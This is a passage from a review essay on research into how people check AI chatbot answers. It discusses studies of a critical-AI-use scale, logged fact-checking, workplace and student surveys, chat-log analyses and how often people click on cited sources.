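People who scored one point higher on the scale were on average 6.9 percentage points more accurate, which is about 0.8 more correct judgments out of 12 statements (95% interval about 0.4 to 1.3). One point is a large difference, like that between answering "neither agree nor disagree" to every item and answering "agree" to every item. The correlation between the scale and accuracy was about .25, so 58 of every 100 people above average on the scale would also be above average in accuracy.

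The links with checking itself were weaker. Even the verification part explained only 4% of the differences in how much checking the same people reported a few minutes later. The setting may be partly responsible, since the instructions said twice that participants didn't need search engines or other AI tools, and participants earned £1.70 for about 17 minutes' work. People who check an answer that affects them, such as the law on giving notice to a landlord, might not check one about Everest in a study.

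Most of the advantage in accuracy came from the six statements without a usable link. People who scored one point higher on the scale got about 0.6 more of these right on average, compared with 0.2 more of the six with a relevant link. Judging from the published standard errors, this difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers treat missing evidence as a reason to look elsewhere. This makes sense, because a search outside the chatbot helps most when the chatbot offers no useful source. However, high scorers would show the same pattern if they simply knew more.

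### Checking, knowledge and the "Unsure" button

If high scorers were more accurate only because they checked more, the scale's correlation with accuracy would equal its correlation with checking multiplied by the correlation between checking and accuracy. The scale correlated with reported checking at about .15 and with accuracy at .25, so checking and accuracy would have to correlate at about 1.7, above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

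Measuring checking with one rough question probably understates the link, and with 191 people the true correlation could be as high as .28. Even then, checking would have to determine accuracy almost completely. Lau and colleagues don't report whether the people who checked more were more accurate, although they collected the data to find out.

Prior knowledge probably explains part of this. Someone who remembers that the first official ascent of Everest was in 1953 can reject the claim about Mallory without clicking a link, and ten participants named prior knowledge, such as their own memory, as their method. A relevant link gives everyone else the information they need, so prior knowledge should matter most when there isn't one. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure what participants already knew.

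Another possibility is that high scorers were more willing to commit to an answer. On the statements with a relevant link, each additional scale point was associated with 3.5 percentage points more correct answers and 3.5 points fewer "Unsure" answers, although neither result was significant. The share of definite but wrong answers therefore hardly changed. For the verification part alone, each point was associated with 4.7 points more correct answers and 2.4 points fewer "Unsure" answers, so about half of that gain came from fewer definite but wrong answers.

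The researchers don't give the share of "Unsure" answers for statements without a usable link. On those statements, a person who replaces "Unsure" with a coin toss gains half a correct answer on average, so one or two extra guesses could produce the whole 0.6 advantage.

Participants filled in the scale before the task, which Lau and colleagues take as evidence that doing well on it didn't lead them to describe themselves as careful. The order does rule that out, but reading thirteen statements about using AI critically also gives participants a good idea of what the study is about. Those who have just said that they check AI answers may feel they should do so, or at least say afterwards that they did.

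### How much could a trait add?

Study 6 did not measure need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking or the Big Five. We can still estimate how much each trait might contribute to accuracy through the habits the scale measures, by multiplying the trait's correlation with the scale in the earlier studies by the scale's correlation with accuracy (.25).

| Trait | Correlation with the scale | Estimated correlation with accuracy through the scale | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is more accurate |
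|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | .36 | .09 | 53% |
| Openness | .22 | .055 | 52% |
| Extraversion | .21 | .05 | 52% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .20 | .05 | 52% |
| Conscientiousness | .05 | .01 | 50% |

The estimated correlation between openness and accuracy is about .05, so openness explains about 0.3% of the variance in accuracy. Knowing which of the two colleagues is more open would barely help in guessing which one judges AI statements better. Reliably detecting a correlation this small would take about 2,600 people.

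The calculation assumes that a trait is related to accuracy only through what the scale measures. That is unlikely. Open people may read more and know more, for example, which would help them even if they never checked an AI answer. The full relation between a trait and accuracy is

*r*(trait, accuracy) = *r*(trait, scale) × *r*(scale, accuracy) + everything that bypasses the scale

and the two correlations on the right place almost no limit on the last term. With values of .22 and .25, the total could mathematically lie anywhere from about −.89 to 1. Earlier work on headlines suggests that the part that bypasses the scale can be large. Hubeny and colleagues, for example, found correlations of .28 and .37 for actively open-minded thinking in studies that had nothing to do with AI.

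The estimate also assumes that correlations found in one group hold in another, because none of the people who did the fact-checking task in Study 6 took the trait questionnaires. So .05 is a reasonable guess at how much openness adds through self-reported AI habits, but a poor guess at how much open and less open people differ overall.

### Why didn't high scorers do better on trick questions?

The scale did worse in an earlier comparison with a performance test. In Study 3, Lau and colleagues gave 376 people a four-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, expecting those who scored as more critical of AI to do better. If anything, they did slightly worse, with a correlation of −.09 (*p* = .08).

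The researchers reply that the test largely measures intelligence, numeracy and working memory, and that many people have seen the questions before. These criticisms are fair for the original test, which includes a problem about machines making widgets, but less convincing for this version. One question is "A farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died. How many are left?", and the answer, 8, requires no arithmetic. Another is how much dirt there is in a hole of a given size. The answer is none, and only people who miss the trick need to multiply the dimensions.

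Familiarity with the questions doesn't explain much either. The researchers cite as evidence of familiarity that 83% of participants got at least two of the four questions right, but the questions may just be easy. Only 35% correctly answered the question about the hole, which would be surprising if many participants had memorised the answers.

A noisy test can't explain the result either. If the true correlation were .25 and the test's reliability only .40, the researchers should have found a correlation of about .15. That is well outside the 95% interval for the correlation, which runs from about −.19 to .01.

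Their better argument is that the test and the scale concern different activities. A person can compare every AI answer with another source and still wrongly answer that seven sheep are left. On this view, the scale measures a habit of consulting sources and an interest in AI, so it needn't be related to doubting one's own intuitions.

Another performance test gave a more encouraging result. Dziubanovska and Maslii surveyed 210 economics students in Ukraine and used the Watson–Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal to test how well they drew conclusions and judged arguments. Among the AI habits examined, fact-checking AI content and willingness to consult someone when in doubt were most strongly associated with scores. Judging an argument is closer to judging an AI answer than solving a riddle is, so this result supports the idea that the choice of test matters. However, the students' fact-checking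 was also self-reported.

If Lau's team is right, we shouldn't expect high scorers on the scale to resist a chatbot's wrong answers to the similar puzzles Shaw and Nave used.

### Recording what people open

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by recording which pages they visit. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants could use any source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

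The participants tended to check either every answer or none. Of these participants, 82 visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. About 90% of the variation in whether someone opened such a page came from differences between people, as calculated from the published variances. The question itself made almost no difference, and people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong (*p* = .92).

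Afterwards, participants described how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Their accounts give a rather different picture from the log.

| | According to their own accounts | According to the log of non-AI pages |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every time | 33 | 82 |
| Checked sometimes | 115 | 54 |
| Never checked, or didn't mention it | 51 | 63 |

More than half of the participants said they checked selectively, such as when an answer sounded wrong. In the logs, only about a quarter had checked outside pages for some questions and not others. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because some people may have been thinking of checks with another AI, and the researchers don't match each person's account to their log. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about questionnaire items such as "I sometimes check other sources or expert opinions to help judge what AI says".

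Participants also differed widely in the small study *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), where two considered verification in every search task and five used no verification tactics.

Checking can be much rarer when researchers don't encourage it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that, of the chatbots tested, ChatGPT had the highest rates, with participants hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, put a "Web Search" button next to the chatbot and told people that the extension was recording their visits. Many people abandoned the survey rather than install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

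Time spent on a task is easier to record than page visits but harder to interpret. In the large experiment *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people spent longer when the AI's answer came with reference links. They may have been checking the answer, or they may just have had more to read.

We would expect such consistent differences between people if personality affects checking. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust in chatbots and familiarity with AI terms (which they call chatbot literacy), not any of the personality traits. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit outside pages. By a standard approximation, the odds fell to a little under half with each additional standard deviation of trust, averaged over everyone. The consistency also comes from a single sitting, in which someone could have decided at the first question to look everything up and stuck to it.

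### Did the people who checked get more answers right?

Visiting more non-AI pages made no detectable difference to accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose facts on which sources disagree, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot said that elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was dolphins. Several websites make the same mistake, so a person who checked the answer but stopped at the first website that agreed with the chatbot would still be wrong.

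In Study 6, by contrast, a relevant link led directly to the evidence. The two studies show how much the value of checking depends on what people find. Reading the law itself is likely to help with a question about tenancy law, but a second website may have copied the same error.

People who generally consulted other AI tools more were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so as a strategy. But they were no more accurate than usual on the questions for which they consulted other tools more than usual. This suggests that something else about them explains their greater accuracy, although most people varied too little in how they checked to settle the question. The benefit was also clear only when the original chatbot was right, so the second AI may have mostly reassured people about correct answers instead of exposing wrong ones.

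People with higher chatbot literacy were not significantly more likely to open other sources, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. Their odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in literacy. They may have been better at weighing what they read. People who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong and more accurate when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The people who trusted chatbots least therefore judged the answers no better overall, although they checked the most.

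## Everyday use: who checks at work and in study

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment knew that a browser extension was recording them, and they had nothing at stake in their answers. At work or university, people choose which AI answers to check, and their time, their knowledge and the consequences of a mistake vary from task to task. The main surveys of such use measured a general disposition to reflect or think critically, not need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking or the Big Five, so they show only indirectly how much those traits matter.

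### Reasons for checking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week (*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 2025). They asked each person to describe three tasks they had done with AI, and to say whether they had thought critically during each one and why or why not.

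People said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%). The true share may be lower, because the survey began with illustrations of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, which may have prompted some people to say yes. The illustrations also show that the survey used the term broadly. Only 114 of the 319 people described comparing AI output with outside sources or their own expertise, and 23 described inspecting the sources the AI cited.

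| Reason people gave | Number who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| **For thinking critically** | |
| Avoiding harm from a mistake | 116 |
| Improving the quality of the work | 74 |
| Learning to do the task better | 13 |
| **For not doing so, or for finding it hard** | |
| Trusting or relying on the AI | 83 |
| Not knowing how to improve the AI's response | 72 |
| Not being able to judge the response | 58 |
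| Seeing the task as trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| Seeing it as someone else's job | 11 |

The possible consequences of an error were the most common reason for care. A pharmacist double-checked a training record because a mistake might have led to suspension, and a nurse compared a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. A sales representative, by contrast, had a daily quota to meet and little time to think about what the AI produced. The representative may be just as conscientious as the nurse, because being dutiful in sales may mean meeting the quota. This is one reason to doubt that conscientiousness has the same effect on checking in every job.

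These counts come from what people happened to write, so they give only a rough ranking. Someone who didn't mention time may still have been short of it. Lee and colleagues also didn't rate how serious an error would have been in each task, so they can't compare the effect of the stakes with that of a person's disposition.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee and colleagues do make that comparison for other influences, using a regression to predict whether people reported thinking critically about a task. The last column in the table shows roughly what the overall figure of 59% would become with a one-step increase on each measure.

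| Predictor | One step | Odds ratio | Share reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task | 1 point out of 5 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | 1 point out of 5 | 1.30 | 65% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | 1 point out of 5 | 1.36 | 66% |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work | 1 standard deviation | 1.68 | 71% |
| General trust in generative AI | 1 standard deviation | 0.99 (not significant) | 59% |

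The three confidence ratings apply to a single task. A programmer may be sure that ChatGPT can fix a spelling mistake but doubt that it can design a database. The tendency to reflect is the closest measure in the survey to a personality trait, and it was a good predictor. Its odds ratio can't be compared directly with the one for confidence in the AI because the units differ. The two would be equally strong predictors if confidence ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75 points (0.52/0.69, using the logarithms of the odds ratios). If the ratings varied more than that, confidence in the AI was the stronger predictor.

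The result for reflection has a weakness. People filled in the reflection questionnaire after describing their three tasks, and someone who has just written three accounts of thinking carefully will probably agree that they are a reflective person. As with the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale, the result relies on using one self-report to predict another.

General trust in AI made no difference once the regression controlled for confidence in the AI on the particular task. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust strongly predicted following the AI's wrong answers, but participants did only one kind of task, so their ratings may have reflected confidence in its puzzle-solving more than general trust.

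The link between confidence in the AI and less critical thinking may not be a sign of overreliance. Checking is less useful when an answer is less likely to be wrong, so people who think less about tasks the AI does well may be using their time sensibly. Nobody recorded whether the AI was right in any of the 936 examples. Confidence in oneself is also only a rough guide to expertise. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who considered themselves experts were no harder to mislead.

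### Tired students

A disposition to think critically may also help less when someone is tired. Zuin and Donadel (2026), in *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, tested this with 383 Italian university students, 332 of whom had used generative AI in the previous three months. The students completed Sosu's critical thinking questionnaire and a nine-item scale of decision fatigue, the mental exhaustion that is supposed to follow from making many decisions. They also rated how often they used AI output without substantial changes for six kinds of academic task, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

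Students with a stronger critical thinking disposition reported using unchanged AI output less often in all six tasks, but the link was statistically significant only for information search. Fatigue had no significant direct link with using unchanged output in any task. The more interesting question was whether the link with critical thinking depended on how tired students were.

Critical thinking and fatigue interacted most clearly when students used AI to revise their own text. Among students one standard deviation below average in fatigue, each extra point on the critical thinking questionnaire went with a rating 0.072 lower for using output unchanged. This figure implies that scores are totals out of 55, so five extra points would go with a rating about 0.36 lower. Among students one standard deviation above average in fatigue, five extra points went with a rating about 0.34 higher. The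 interaction explained an extra 5.4% of the variance in ratings for text revision and 4.0% for getting feedback, and both results remained significant after strict correction for testing six tasks. The interactions for quizzes (2.2%) and information search (1.7%) remained significant only under a lenient correction. Writing new text and generating ideas showed no significant interaction.

Zuin and Donadel conclude that fatigue weakens the protection that critical thinking gives. The results for information search fit this conclusion, since the link with critical thinking disappeared among the most tired students. But the theory doesn't explain why, in text revision, the more critical of the tired students accepted more. If tired people can't use their disposition, critical and uncritical students should behave alike. Tired but careful students may be saving their attention for riskier work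 and letting the AI fix their punctuation.

Using output unchanged is also different from accepting it uncritically. A student may read every suggested correction, agree with all of them and use them unchanged. Lee and colleagues make the same point about office work, where deciding not to edit can result from careful thought.

Even the division between a lasting disposition and a passing state is not entirely clear. Zuin and Donadel treat fatigue as a state, but they measured it only once and did not induce it. One of their items concerns difficulty absorbing information and basing decisions on it, which some people would report even when well rested. Surveying the same students on both easier and harder days would show whether their use of AI changes with their fatigue or whether some students are more easily overwhelmed in general.

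### Delegating, asking for help and collaborating

The same student may paste a chatbot's essay into one assignment and argue with the chatbot about a proof in another. In *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues distinguish reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative patterns of reliance. They add that the pattern depends on the task, and students may behave very differently when coding, for example. A score for reliance on AI that ignores these patterns would group people who question the answers with people who copy them.

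Yin, Gan and Zhao (2026), in *Associations between generative AI usage orientations and critical thinking disposition*, used some of the same statements in a survey of 430 students in China. They measured three ways of using AI, and a student could score high on more than one:

- Tool: handing over a task and using the output with little change.
- Guidance: asking for explanations, examples or clues while still working on the problem.
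- Collaboration: adjusting prompts, supplying context and developing the output over several exchanges.

Tool scores had almost no correlation with critical thinking disposition (−.04, or 0.2% of the variance). But in a regression that included all three ways of using AI, Tool had a clear negative weight (−.19), while Guidance (.13) and Collaboration (.32) had positive weights. Together, the three explained 10% of the variance in disposition beyond what background and general experience with AI explained.

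The two results for Tool can both be right. Suppose that students who delegate a lot also tend to collaborate a lot (a correlation of .30), and that collaboration correlates with disposition at .45. By the formula used earlier for openness and need for cognition, a raw correlation of −.044 for delegating then becomes a weight of (−.044 − .45 × .30)/(1 − .30²), or about −.20. The raw correlation would be close to zero because heavy users do more of both, and the positive link between collaborating and disposition offsets the negative link with delegating.

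Which figure matters depends on the question. A lecturer who knows only that a student often hands in AI text can infer almost nothing about that student's disposition without also knowing how else the student uses AI. The positive result for Collaboration isn't strictly about scrutiny, because some of the Collaboration statements are about working efficiently and feeling that one's work has improved.

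### What people write back to a chatbot

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't rely on memory as surveys do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed two large collections of conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to donate. A language model sorted 368,644 user replies to answers that could be checked. It classed each reply as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) or accepting (carrying on without doing either).

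Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. However, asking a chatbot whether it is sure isn't verification, and the figure leaves out every answer that nobody replied to. The data would therefore miss both colleagues with the tenancy question, since one closed the chat to look up the law and the other closed it to write the letter.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives much lower figures for its own chatbot, Claude. In 9,830 conversations with several exchanges, all from one week in January 2026, users checked facts in 8.7%, questioned the reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%. These are shares of whole conversations, which might be expected to be higher than shares of single replies. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap with Biswas and Lin, who counted any disagreement, including "that didn't work" from someone fixing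 a computer, whereas Anthropic looked for more specific behaviour.

Users seem to question work less when it looks finished. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations, compared with 9.2% otherwise. They may take polish as a sign of quality, as Chaiken's model would predict. But Anthropic points out that users may test an app by running it, which the chat doesn't record, and that facts may matter less in a page design than in a legal analysis.

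Scrutiny was very uneven between conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five eligible replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. These high-scrutiny conversations made up 14% of those about technical help but only 5% of those about writing. Overall, differences between conversations accounted for 21% of the variance in whether a reply showed scrutiny.

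The 21% limits what personality could explain in these data, because a person's traits don't change during a chat. Even a trait that perfectly predicted which conversations had the most scrutiny would correlate with scrutiny in a single reply at only about .45 (√.207). The real figure must be lower, since conversations also differ in subject and in how many mistakes the chatbot makes. Personality could still predict how often someone checks over a year better than it predicts what they do with one answer.

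### How often people open a source

Opening a cited source is closer to verification, and people seldom do it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

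Pew Research Center researchers collected the search pages in April, some weeks after the visits, so they had to assume that Google had shown the same summaries in March. People who wanted a cinema's opening time also had little reason to read further. Even so, 1% is far below the 12% of references that people clicked on with ChatGPT in the study described earlier. Those participants knew that they were in a study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* reports that they rated their satisfaction highly, mostly above 4.0, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

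Chatbots often appeal to authority without linking to a source. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Their method of detecting such appeals produced many false positives, but even after correcting for these, there were 10 to 20 appeals for every address. A user who wants to check an answer without a link must find the source alone, which takes time and some idea of where to look.

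People in the browsing data differed widely in how often they clicked on search results. Based on the published model, a typical person clicked on a result on about 6% of pages without a summary. Someone one standard deviation above average would have done so on about 25%, and someone one standard deviation below on about 1%. Some of this variation must reflect what people search for, but that leaves plenty that traits could explain.

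Nobody has used these data to explain who checks. Biswas and Lin, Chapekis and colleagues, and Anthropic did not measure personality. The browsing study had a panel of known people who could have completed a six-item need for cognition form in under a minute, so combining personality and browsing data seems feasible. The chat logs would be harder to use, because the researchers can't contact the users to give them a questionnaire.

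### Do thinking dispositions shape AI use, or the reverse?

Zuin and Donadel treated critical thinking disposition as something students bring to AI. A month later, Yin and colleagues published a model that treated the same disposition, measured with the same 11 statements, as an outcome of how students use AI. Each team surveyed its students only once, and a correlation is the same whichever variable is treated as the cause, so neither survey can show which direction is right. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own survey.

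Influence in either direction is plausible. Students who like to question things may collaborate with a chatbot because copying bores them. Regular copying may also leave students with less practice in questioning things, as in the "cognitive debt cycle" that Choudhuri and colleagues fear. A third factor could also produce the correlation. For example, a teacher who insists on sources might change both how students use AI and how they describe their thinking.

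Measuring the same people twice would help. Researchers could then estimate two equations:

- disposition later = *a* × disposition now + *b* × habits now
- habits later = *c* × habits now + *d* × disposition now

If AI habits change how people think, *b* should differ from zero, and if disposition shapes AI habits, *d* should differ from zero. Both effects could occur together.

Lasting differences between people can look like an effect of one thing on another. The chat logs contain an example on a much shorter timescale. Biswas and Lin found that users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. When they compared replies only within the same conversation, the figure fell to −2.9 points. It was +3.9 among conversations with at least ten suitable replies. Among those with at least five, a correction for short conversations raised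 the estimate from near zero to 7.6 points. Most of the apparent effect therefore arose because some conversations contain more questioning throughout. A study of AI habits and disposition would face the same problem, and would need several rounds of questionnaires to separate a change in a person from a difference between people.

Experiments can establish the direction of causation more directly, but so far they have mostly measured performance. Zuin and Donadel describe one in which students with unrestricted access to a GPT chatbot did better on practice problems but worse than a control group in the exam, which they took without AI. Yin and colleagues, however, cite a synthesis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments in which teaching supported by generative AI moderately improved higher-order thinking on average, though results varied a lot. Both findings suggest that AI use can change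 students' abilities, but neither shows that it changes their dispositions, since a student who loses a skill may remain just as curious.

In a later experiment, Hou, Zhu and colleagues tested an intervention to change students' habits. It reduced thoughtless use of AI and the adoption of AI-generated content, and the groups that received it produced more creative solutions. The students' habits evidently changed more readily than their self-reported critical thinking, which didn't improve significantly, though a small improvement may have gone undetected.
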